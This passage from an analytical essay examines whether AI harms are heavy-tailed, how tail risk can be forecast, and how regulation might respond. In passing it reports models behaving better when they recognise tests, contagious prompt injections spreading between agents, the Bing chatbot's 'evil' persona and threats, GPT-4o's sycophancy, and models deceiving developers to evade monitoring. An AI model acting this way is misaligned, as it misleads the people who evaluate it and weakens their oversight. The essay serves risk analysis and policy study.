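In that example, the test and deployment queries could even come from the same population. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for models. A developer can reduce the mismatch by testing on recent queries from real users, although this won't reveal tricks that nobody has invented yet. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two populations of queries can be very similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst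 cases.

Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, about a thousand times further than the forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked. They expect the method to work at that scale because the line has to extend only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But rarer kinds of failure can appear with each tenfold increase in queries, and a plot of the test scores can't show how many queries it will take for them to appear.

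### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of queries into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment with a model told to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but it also raised the highest probability that the model would reveal the password from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any correction that would reduce the error by raising a query's risk.

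With that safeguard, they trained a small language model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Each password came with 935 prompts that tried to extract it, and about three of these used a much stronger kind of attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no strong attacks, while the other 891 prompts nearly always included at least one. This training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training the model only to keep the password secret. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

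The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error 14-fold, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. After a further statistical correction to both forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold with predictability training and 26-fold with ordinary training.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts at training ruined the models' replies. Gentler training left the replies normal, cut the forecasts' squared error to about a third, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

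These results show that training can give the tail of a small model's risk scores a more predictable shape. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the language-model scores covered only the first word or part of a word in each reply. Training also requires deployment-sized sets of queries, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on kinds of query they had trained on. A trick missing from both training and testing could still make the forecast far too low.

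Training a model against a score can also make the score less trustworthy. The model might learn to reveal the password later in its reply, where the score wouldn't detect it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. That is reassuring for this task, but other tasks would need their own checks.

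### Models that recognize tests

Even a perfect sample of deployment queries can mislead if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. More queries would make the estimate of its test behaviour more precise but would not remove this bias. If a model recognizes nine in ten test queries and answers all of those safely, the test understates the frequency of bad answers about tenfold. To correct for this, a tester would need to know how often the model recognizes tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

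In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center writes that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated", but gives no measurements to support such a general claim. If even some models recognize tests, better results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a new model gives fewer bad answers than an older one but also says more often that it is being tested. The developer can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

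### Estimating the risk from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a model's internal structure, rather than sampled answers, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. An analyst would start with a description of the possible inputs, work out roughly how they affect each layer of the network, and then estimate the probability that a separate detector would flag the output as catastrophic. This might reveal a danger even if no one has found an input that triggers it, and even if the model deliberately behaves well during tests.

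Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But a common cause could activate them together, just as one could disable both diesel generators in a nuclear plant. If one input in a billion activates all 20, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹. The method therefore has to find such connections inside the model.

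*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the first test on language models, using models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often each model would produce a particular word or symbol, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods based on the models' internal structure did better than ordinary sampling but generally worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to cause the output and then adjusts the estimate to account for that search.

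*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a newer internal method, tested on models of the same sizes. It often beat the best earlier internal method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The earlier method could still do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that bias.

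The clearest success so far is with simple, untrained networks whose weights are random. For these networks, the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. It used about as much computation as running a network on 5,695 random inputs. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling was less accurate than guessing zero.

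Trained networks are much harder because training creates structure that the calculation doesn't account for. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center to improve these methods, says that methods for trained networks are "remarkably hard" to produce and that the current ones break down in deeper networks. The centre also has no catastrophe detector of the kind its proposal needs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the centre has spent very little time on real-world inputs. In *Returning to ARC*, the director gives the centre about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete. Developers of leading models still have to rely mainly on sampled behaviour.

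### A forecast of frequency, not severity

All these methods estimate how often a model will produce a bad output. As with the nuclear precursor scores, a finite average probability doesn't make the average harm finite. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, a dangerous answer counts the same whether it goes to a curious student or to someone with a laboratory and a plan to kill people.

A tester could make separate forecasts for vague instructions, partly correct ones and complete ones. That would show how much rarer the more dangerous answers are and help in deciding which safeguards to improve. The harm would still depend on who received the answer, what they could do with it, and whether anyone stopped them. The forecast of 30 bad answers in a billion queries would be the same whether none of them hurt anyone or one led to thousands of deaths.

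## Are AI harms likely to be heavy-tailed?

No record of AI harm includes the amounts needed to estimate the tail, and tests before release count bad answers but don't measure the damage those answers do. The remaining evidence is indirect. Heavy tails in other fields had recognisable causes, and we can ask whether AI has the same ones.

| Field | Tail index | What makes the largest events so large | Ceiling on one event | Do small and large events share causes? | Did the process change? |
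|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1.4, or higher with a higher threshold | Attackers who want many deaths | What the weapon can do | Doubtful | Yes |
| Wars | About 0.5 | Escalation | World population | The fitted curves assume so | Disputed |
| Nuclear power | 0.55 to 0.7 | One failure sets off the next | Unknown | Partly | Yes |
| Aviation | – | Number of people on board | People on board and below | Only if the same barriers fail | Yes, it became safer |
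| Industrial plants | – | Escape of stored material | Material on site and people nearby | Leaks do, most injuries don't | Yes |
| Banks | 0.7 to 1.2 | Lawsuits, rogue trading, very large banks | The bank's value | Mostly not | Yes |
| Cyber | 0.4 to 0.5 for records, 0.6 to 1.2 for money, or a lognormal | Very large data holdings, shared software | One victim's value, but far more for a shared flaw | Not when one flaw hits many victims | Yes for frequency, disputed for severity |

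For aviation and industrial plants, the useful evidence came from near misses and barriers rather than a fitted tail. The other fields share three causes of heavy tails that could also apply to AI: damage that multiplies, components that many victims use, and adversaries who look for the largest effect.

### Harm that spreads from one agent to the next

A nuclear accident grows when each failure tends to set off a worse one. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money or changing software with little supervision, could cause a similar cascade by passing errors or malicious instructions to each other. Trout and colleagues describe experiments with contagious prompt injections. A prompt injection is text, hidden for example in a web page or an email, that an agent mistakes for an instruction, and a contagious one makes the agent pass the text on.

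The size of such an outbreak depends heavily on how many others each compromised agent goes on to compromise. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that this number varies randomly around a fixed average (following a Poisson distribution) and that the supply of vulnerable agents is very large.

| Average number of further agents compromised | Outbreaks that reach 100 agents | Outbreaks that reach 10,000 agents |
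|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in 60 billion | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | Practically none |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% |

If each compromised agent infects an average of exactly 1 other, outbreak sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5. If the average is slightly below 1, the tail looks similar at first and then drops off sharply. Above 1, an outbreak usually either dies out early or reaches a large share of vulnerable agents, which would look like a dragon king. An analyst who had seen only small outbreaks at an average of 0.9 would have no warning that a slightly more contagious attack could spread that far.

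So far, researchers have only demonstrated that such attacks are possible. Trout and colleagues also describe a milder feedback loop from early 2023. Users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts during later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Neither this nor any other failure among interacting agents has caused a catastrophic loss. That is some reassurance, but few people have looked for such failures. Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people in the world study them full-time.

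### One model behind many products

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues take from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. If the three companies had equal shares, a defect in one company's models would reach about 27 percent of deployments. A weakness common to all language models could reach nearly everyone.

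In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable. Many users found that it had become sycophantic and would, for example, reinforce a user's delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later. One company had changed the behaviour of a widely used product all at once, and it was also able to undo the change.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, rated kinds of AI loss against the usual conditions for insurance. Two conditions matter for the tail: losses should be independent and limited in size. They judged that both conditions hold for false statements by a model and for the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes after training, but that neither holds for the failure of a major model provider. They found no public insurance product that covers the combined loss across many insurers' customers.

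These ratings come from public documents and expert judgment because the insurers have published no useful claims data. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss from a provider's failure unbounded because the number of dependent businesses keeps growing. The loss can't exceed the number of customers multiplied by the most that each can lose, but that limit is probably too high to be much comfort in practice.

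Shared dependence produces a heavy tail only if defects vary greatly in reach, with most affecting one feature or one type of request and a few affecting almost everything. If every defect affected all of a provider's customers equally, the events would all be about the same size. Such variation is plausible for software, but nobody has measured it for AI models.

Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding. But agents often fail by giving plausible but wrong answers, and a backup is less useful then because the developer has no signal to switch.

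### Attackers with better tools

AI-assisted hackers attack the same companies and networks as other hackers, so the damage they do should have a similar distribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With the AI available at the time, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models, and all four factors contributed.

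Successful attacks become more frequent when there are more attackers, more attempts per attacker or a higher success rate. If each of these rises by half, successful attacks become 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as common. If the tail index is 0.9, as one study found for the cost of cyberattacks, the typical worst attack of the year then becomes about 3.9 times as expensive, even though the severity distribution hasn't changed.

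If AI also doubled the damage from every attack, the worst loss would double again, but the tail index would stay the same. The tail would become heavier only if AI increased the largest losses by a greater proportion than ordinary ones, perhaps by helping attackers reach bigger and better-defended targets. Murray and colleagues consider that possibility, but they don't have enough evidence to determine whether AI has this effect. The estimates for one of their models came from nine security experts, who disagreed much more about quantities, including damage, than about probabilities. The estimates for the other models came from language models playing the part of experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

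### Are the worst losses growing?

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst loss from a single incident is rising even as incidents per use fall. Besides the invented airline refund and the solar company's lawsuit, they cite a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They argue that losses are growing because companies give AI more consequential work while its reliability improves more slowly than its capabilities.

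The explanation is reasonable, but the examples don't establish a trend. The 2022 airline refund case was famous, but it wasn't the worst AI harm up to that time, since an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in 2018. The later amounts are mostly claims and expected settlements. The worst case also tends to get larger as the record grows, even if incidents in general aren't becoming more severe.

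Losses can grow larger without their distribution becoming heavier-tailed. Trout and colleagues write only that the losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the largest ones.

### A heavy tail derived from a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a heavy tail from theory. In the model, an AI system's behaviour depends on a quantity c that varies at random. Perrier leaves open what c measures, but suggests it could be the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on the system. The system is stable and does no damage unless c exceeds a threshold c*, in which case it jumps to a new state and does damage Y.

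The argument assumes that the quantity c has some chance of landing just above the threshold, and that the damage grows without limit as c approaches the threshold from above. A system that has barely crossed the threshold is therefore the most destructive.

Perrier concludes that the chance of damage above y equals the chance that c exceeds c* + η(y), where c* is the threshold and η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. This can't be right, because it implies that every crossing of the threshold does infinite damage. The chance of damage above y should fall to zero as y grows, but under this formula it falls only to the chance of crossing the threshold.

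The argument can be repaired. If damage is greatest just past the threshold, it exceeds y only when c falls in the narrow strip *between* c* and c* + η(y). Suppose damage is proportional to (c − c*)^(−k). The width of the strip is then proportional to y^(−1/k), so for large y

P(Y > y) ≈ constant × y^(−1/k)

This is a power law with tail index 1/k. The distribution of c hardly matters, as long as c is about equally likely to take any value just above the threshold.

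But Perrier's example violates the second assumption. It uses a standard model called a fold, in which the new state is proportional to √(c − c*), where c* is the threshold. The system therefore changes little when c is just past the threshold, and damage is large only when c is far past it. So the tail of the damage depends on the tail of c.

| How damage depends on c | Distribution of c | Tail of the damage |
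|---|---|---|
| Unlimited at the threshold, k = 2 | Any smooth curve around the threshold | Power law, index 0.5 |
| Unlimited at the threshold, k = 0.5 | Any smooth curve around the threshold | Power law, index 2 |
| Proportional to √(c − c*) | Bell curve | Thinner than a bell curve |
| Proportional to √(c − c*) | Power law, index 1 | Power law, index 2 |
| Proportional to √(c − c*) | Has a maximum | Has a maximum |

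Perrier acknowledges that the distribution of damage could have different kinds of tail, and suggests that computing resources or attacks might grow enough to make the tail heavy. That may be true, but the heavy tail is an assumption of the model, and the paper has no data to test it.

A jump to a state that does great but limited damage seems more realistic than one that does infinite damage. Every crossing of the threshold would then do roughly the same large amount of harm, and few events would fall between these and the smaller incidents. This would again be a dragon king rather than a power law, and we couldn't tell from a record of incidents below the threshold how likely a crossing was or how much harm it would do.

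### Why most failures may stay small

Most uses of AI can't do much harm at once. A chatbot that misleads one customer about a refund costs the company one refund, and a coding agent can delete only the files it has access to. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to adopt AI gradually and keep control of it, as with earlier technologies.

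They argue that a system has to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Companies also have reasons to avoid accidents. Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo, which has a stronger reputation for safety, leads the market.

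Some of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would limit severity as well as frequency. An agent that can access only the files it needs can't delete the rest, and an automatic cut-off can stop a failure from spreading. In the cascade model of nuclear accidents, limiting the damage at each stage could keep severity from following a power law.

They also concede that if a single AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They warn that when many applications rely on the same model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, and compare this to the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their argument for limited harm therefore depends on control staying spread out. The market for AI models is already concentrated, so on this point they largely agree with the insurers. They exclude military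 AI from their analysis.

Gradual adoption also doesn't restrain attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan say in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. For misuse, their case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. There is some evidence that it can. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, using Anthropic's Mythos model, fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. But many hospitals, schools and power grids have much weaker defences than a browser company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers had the advantage for a while when internet worms first appeared. Even a brief advantage could give attackers enough time for one very large attack.

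The main objection to the whole account is that AI may not stay normal for long. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself, and that the resulting systems will make arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much it will change. Prospect reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has also said that current systems sometimes knowingly lie to their users. If so, good behaviour in minor roles is weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it.

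*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later clarification of the same view, warns against "the false comfort of prediction" and says that institutions will have to respond to effects that nobody can foresee. Calling AI "normal" therefore doesn't mean that its harms are thin-tailed. The normal-technology argument is strong for accidents in closely supervised uses, where small failures have time to appear before the system gets more responsibility. It is much weaker for attacks and for defects in a model that thousands of companies already use.

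### Loss of control and engineered pandemics

Some experts worry that AI systems could escape human control, with no clear way for people to regain it, or that terrorists could use AI to create a pandemic. These catastrophes would probably arise in a different way from a chatbot's false statement or a robotaxi collision. If so, a curve fitted to ordinary incidents doesn't apply to them, whether its tail is heavy or thin.

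Perrier's earlier paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), gives a formula for such a mixture, using the example of a warehouse robot:

P(X ≤ x) = (1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × G(x)

F is the distribution of ordinary outcomes, which an analyst can estimate from older machines. G is a heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures, and ε is the small share of cases that come from it. Until there is enough data, experts have to choose ε and the shape of G by judgment.

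Suppose one AI incident in 10,000 comes from G. A record of 1,600 incidents, about as many as the MIT tracker classifies, would then have an 85 percent chance of containing none from G. More precise estimates of F would not help us estimate G.

Someone who models catastrophic losses directly still has to assume a severity distribution. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses an exponential distribution in one of its simplest cases. If the average catastrophe costs $1 billion, the chance that a catastrophe costs more than $10 billion is 1 in 22,000 under an exponential distribution, but about 1 in 160 under a power law with the same average and a tail index of 1.5. A record with no catastrophes can't show which distribution is more accurate.

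For loss of control, people disagree about whether the event is possible at all. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They think research could do something similar for misalignment, but argue that for now we have neither a comparable set of past events nor a precise model from which to calculate a probability. The AI Futures Project is far more worried, but its case also rests on what future systems will be able to do, which a count of past incidents can't resolve. Particular incidents can still be informative as precursors. A model that deceives its developers,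 for instance, has got past one of the barriers meant to prevent a loss of control.

Pandemics are different because we already know that they can be catastrophic. Four of the 17 catastrophes on Steinhardt's list were epidemics, and Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone. The question is how much AI increases the chance that someone starts one deliberately. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA. An analyst could estimate the chance of getting past each of these barriers, as nuclear engineers do, but a record of harmless chatbot errors would not help them estimate whether a supplier would notice a dangerous order.

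### Which AI harms have a heavy tail

The evidence for a heavy tail is best for AI-assisted cyberattacks, because the damage from cyberattacks is already heavy-tailed. As with cyberattacks in general, it is uncertain whether the average loss is finite. Fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, may follow a similar pattern. Leung and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which criminals imitated a senior executive on a video call and took $25 million from the company Arup. However, a single fraud can't take more than the victim can pay.

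Harm from defects in widely used models and from failures that spread among agents could plausibly be heavy-tailed. Either could do far more harm than any incident so far, but neither has caused a catastrophic loss. Some factors that determine the tail are measurable now, such as each provider's share of important uses, how readily agents act on text from other agents, and how quickly developers fix a flaw.

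The harm from an isolated mistake is more likely to be limited. One car crash can kill only the people in and near the vehicles, and one wrong answer usually affects one user. This limit does not apply to a software fault that affects a whole fleet of cars on the same day.

There is no good reason to think that loss of control and engineered pandemics come from the same distribution as everyday AI failures. Asking whether "AI harm" has a heavy tail means treating them as if they do, so the question makes little sense for these events.

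## Rules that wait for incidents: what a moderate record can justify

Lawmakers have to decide when to regulate AI without knowing which of its harms have a heavy tail. They can wait for incidents and write rules in response. Governor Gavin Newsom of California leaned toward this option in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

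### The case for waiting

A rule written before anything has gone wrong may guard against the wrong failure. The reforms after Three Mile Island dealt with weaknesses that the accident had exposed. Rules are also hard to undo once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

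*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting but quotes several people who favour it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing rules until we understand how much danger AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Their position is easier to defend because it leaves room for cheap or reversible measures.

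In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to a common substitute for evidence, forecasters' probability estimates. For human extinction caused by AI, as for misalignment, they see no comparable past events and no reliable theory, and they say no forecaster has a relevant track record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of that extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among "superforecasters", who have excellent records on other questions, was 0.38 percent.

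Track records can't settle the disagreement because exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell with 95 percent confidence which is better if the two predict different events, and roughly 100,000 if they predict the same ones. Even the smaller number is far more than anyone makes.

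This is a strong argument against a burdensome rule whose only justification is someone's guess that the risk is 10 percent. Officials owe an explanation to the people who bear the burden, and a guess is a weak explanation. However, the argument gives no reason to think the risk is low, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence may come too late.

### What five quiet years are worth

Suppose an official thinks that AI catastrophes happen either once in 20 years on average or once in 1,000 years, and considers the two rates equally likely. Each quiet year is slightly more probable under the lower rate, so it should shift the official's belief that way. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the lower rate after n quiet years are

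odds = starting odds × e^(0.049n)

The 0.049 is the difference between the two yearly rates, 0.05 and 0.001.

| Quiet years | Odds in favour of the lower rate | Probability of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 61 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The official's starting beliefs imply an 11 percent chance of a catastrophe during the first five years. That is a large risk to take for a shift from 50 to 56 percent. A catastrophe would be much more informative, since it would multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by 50, but the official wants to prevent one.

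The calculation also shows why a quiet record rarely ends an argument. Someone who starts out 99 percent sure of the lower rate is 99.2 percent sure after five quiet years, and someone who starts at 10 percent is at 12 percent. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree almost as much as they did before.

Sixty-one years is also optimistic, because the technology would have to stay the same for that long. If developers change it so much every three years that earlier experience no longer applies, the official never gets past 54 percent.

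### When moderate incidents help

Moderate incidents can settle how often catastrophes happen much faster than waiting for catastrophes, if the same process produces both. Suppose ten incidents a year exceed some threshold, severity follows a power law, and a catastrophe is anything more than 1,000 times the threshold. One catastrophe every 20 years then implies a tail index of 0.77, and one every 1,000 years implies a lighter tail, with an index of 1.33. About 17 percent of incidents exceed ten times the threshold in the first case and 5 percent in the second, so an analyst can start to tell the two apart without seeing a catastrophe.

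If the lower rate is correct, five years of incidents would typically favour it by about 600 to 1, although luck could easily change that figure twentyfold. A typical record would reach 20 to 1 in less than two and a half years, rather than 61 years.

This improvement depends entirely on assuming that one curve describes both moderate incidents and catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar assumption for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones. The assumption would have failed for injuries at the Texas City refinery. Among AI harms, it is most plausible for AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, but even there the public incident databases lack the amounts needed for the calculation.

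### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting doesn't necessarily fill such gaps because, as Casper and colleagues point out, companies have reasons not to share what they know or even write it down. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a design flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer may later use it in court.

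Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register a model or report incidents is procedural. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, and protection for whistleblowers.

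Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. Their reply is convincing for basic reporting but less so for all 15 measures together, since a small developer could find outside assessments expensive, and Casper and colleagues don't estimate the cost.

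They also compare demands for more evidence to the campaigns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. Bommasani's article did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is imperfect because smokers were already dying in large numbers when the industry asked for more proof, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Ozone depletion is a closer parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

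### What existing laws respond to

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers of the most advanced models. Whether or not anything has gone wrong, they must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents.

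*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers therefore have to assess catastrophes that have never happened. The law's definition of a critical safety incident depends much more on harm that has already occurred.

| Event | Critical safety incident? |
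|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody is hurt | No |
| The theft leads to a death or injury | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt | Yes |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No |

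Deception is the only precursor that counts even if nobody is injured. The hypothetical model that submitted malicious code to a software project would probably not count, because it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer. Stealing a model's weights is a completed step towards misuse, so if the aim is early warning, it seems a mistake to leave out such thefts until someone is injured.

The European Union's AI Act also ties reporting to harm. Once implemented, its Article 73 will require providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss does not qualify.

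More reporting could also backfire if developers expect punishment. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare one developer's safety documents with another's. But Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages people from reporting. AI developers could report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot fine them, as aviation workers do with NASA, and still be required to report serious harm to the regulator.

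A rule can also take effect on evidence of danger, before anyone is harmed. Holden Karnofsky has proposed "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model if it showed a specified dangerous capability. Because the trigger is a test result, the rule is only as reliable as the test, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Catastrophes priced by underwriters

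In *Dark Speculation*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues propose supplementing the record with invented catastrophes. They take the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind.

For AI, one team would write a scenario in similar detail. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate its yearly frequency, λ, and its average loss, m. An agency would add the result to the estimate for events that have already occurred, publish it, and start again with a new scenario:

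expected yearly loss = λ₀m₀ + λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂ + …

The first term covers recorded incidents, and each other term covers one scenario. Suppose recorded incidents cost $200 million a year and underwriters price three scenarios.

| Loss in the scenario | Estimated frequency | Added to the expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Once in 200 years | $50 million |
| $100 billion | Once in 2,000 years | $50 million |
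| $1 trillion | Once in 10,000 years | $100 million |

The total is $400 million, twice what the record alone suggests.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who overlooks such scenarios underestimates the expected loss. But the proof measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimates, so it can't show that those estimates are right. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, which rules out the heaviest tails, and treats catastrophes as independent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, and that an AI system trying to evade its overseers might choose a path that no scenario covers.

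One objection is that a frightening scenario can inflate the estimate of expected harm. If the underwriters thought the trillion-dollar scenario would happen once in 100 years, it would add $10 billion a year to that estimate, more than 30 times everything else combined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that such an error could lead a regulator to ban or delay a system without good reason, especially early on, when there are few other scenarios. They would keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a dramatic story and give it a frequency close to zero. They also say that a horrific imagined outcome should not automatically lead to the strictest rule, and that the exercise should consider how people would respond.

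Having underwriters estimate how often a scenario would occur helps only if they can judge this better than the scenario's writers can. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too, since nobody can check whether once in 10,000 years is more accurate than once in 100. The scenarios may be more useful for finding places to intervene. In one, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison but needs access to a laboratory before releasing it on the subway. Security agencies could watch for attempts to get that access without knowing how often anyone would try such an attack.

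### Asking experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI specialists in late 2025. For each risk they knew well, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They then saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Assuming no new precautions, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

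Forecasting tournaments have given far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. One tournament required 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues counted 1 million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable damage to things like democracy. A $100 billion loss is only about ten times the cost of NotPetya. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to assign extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

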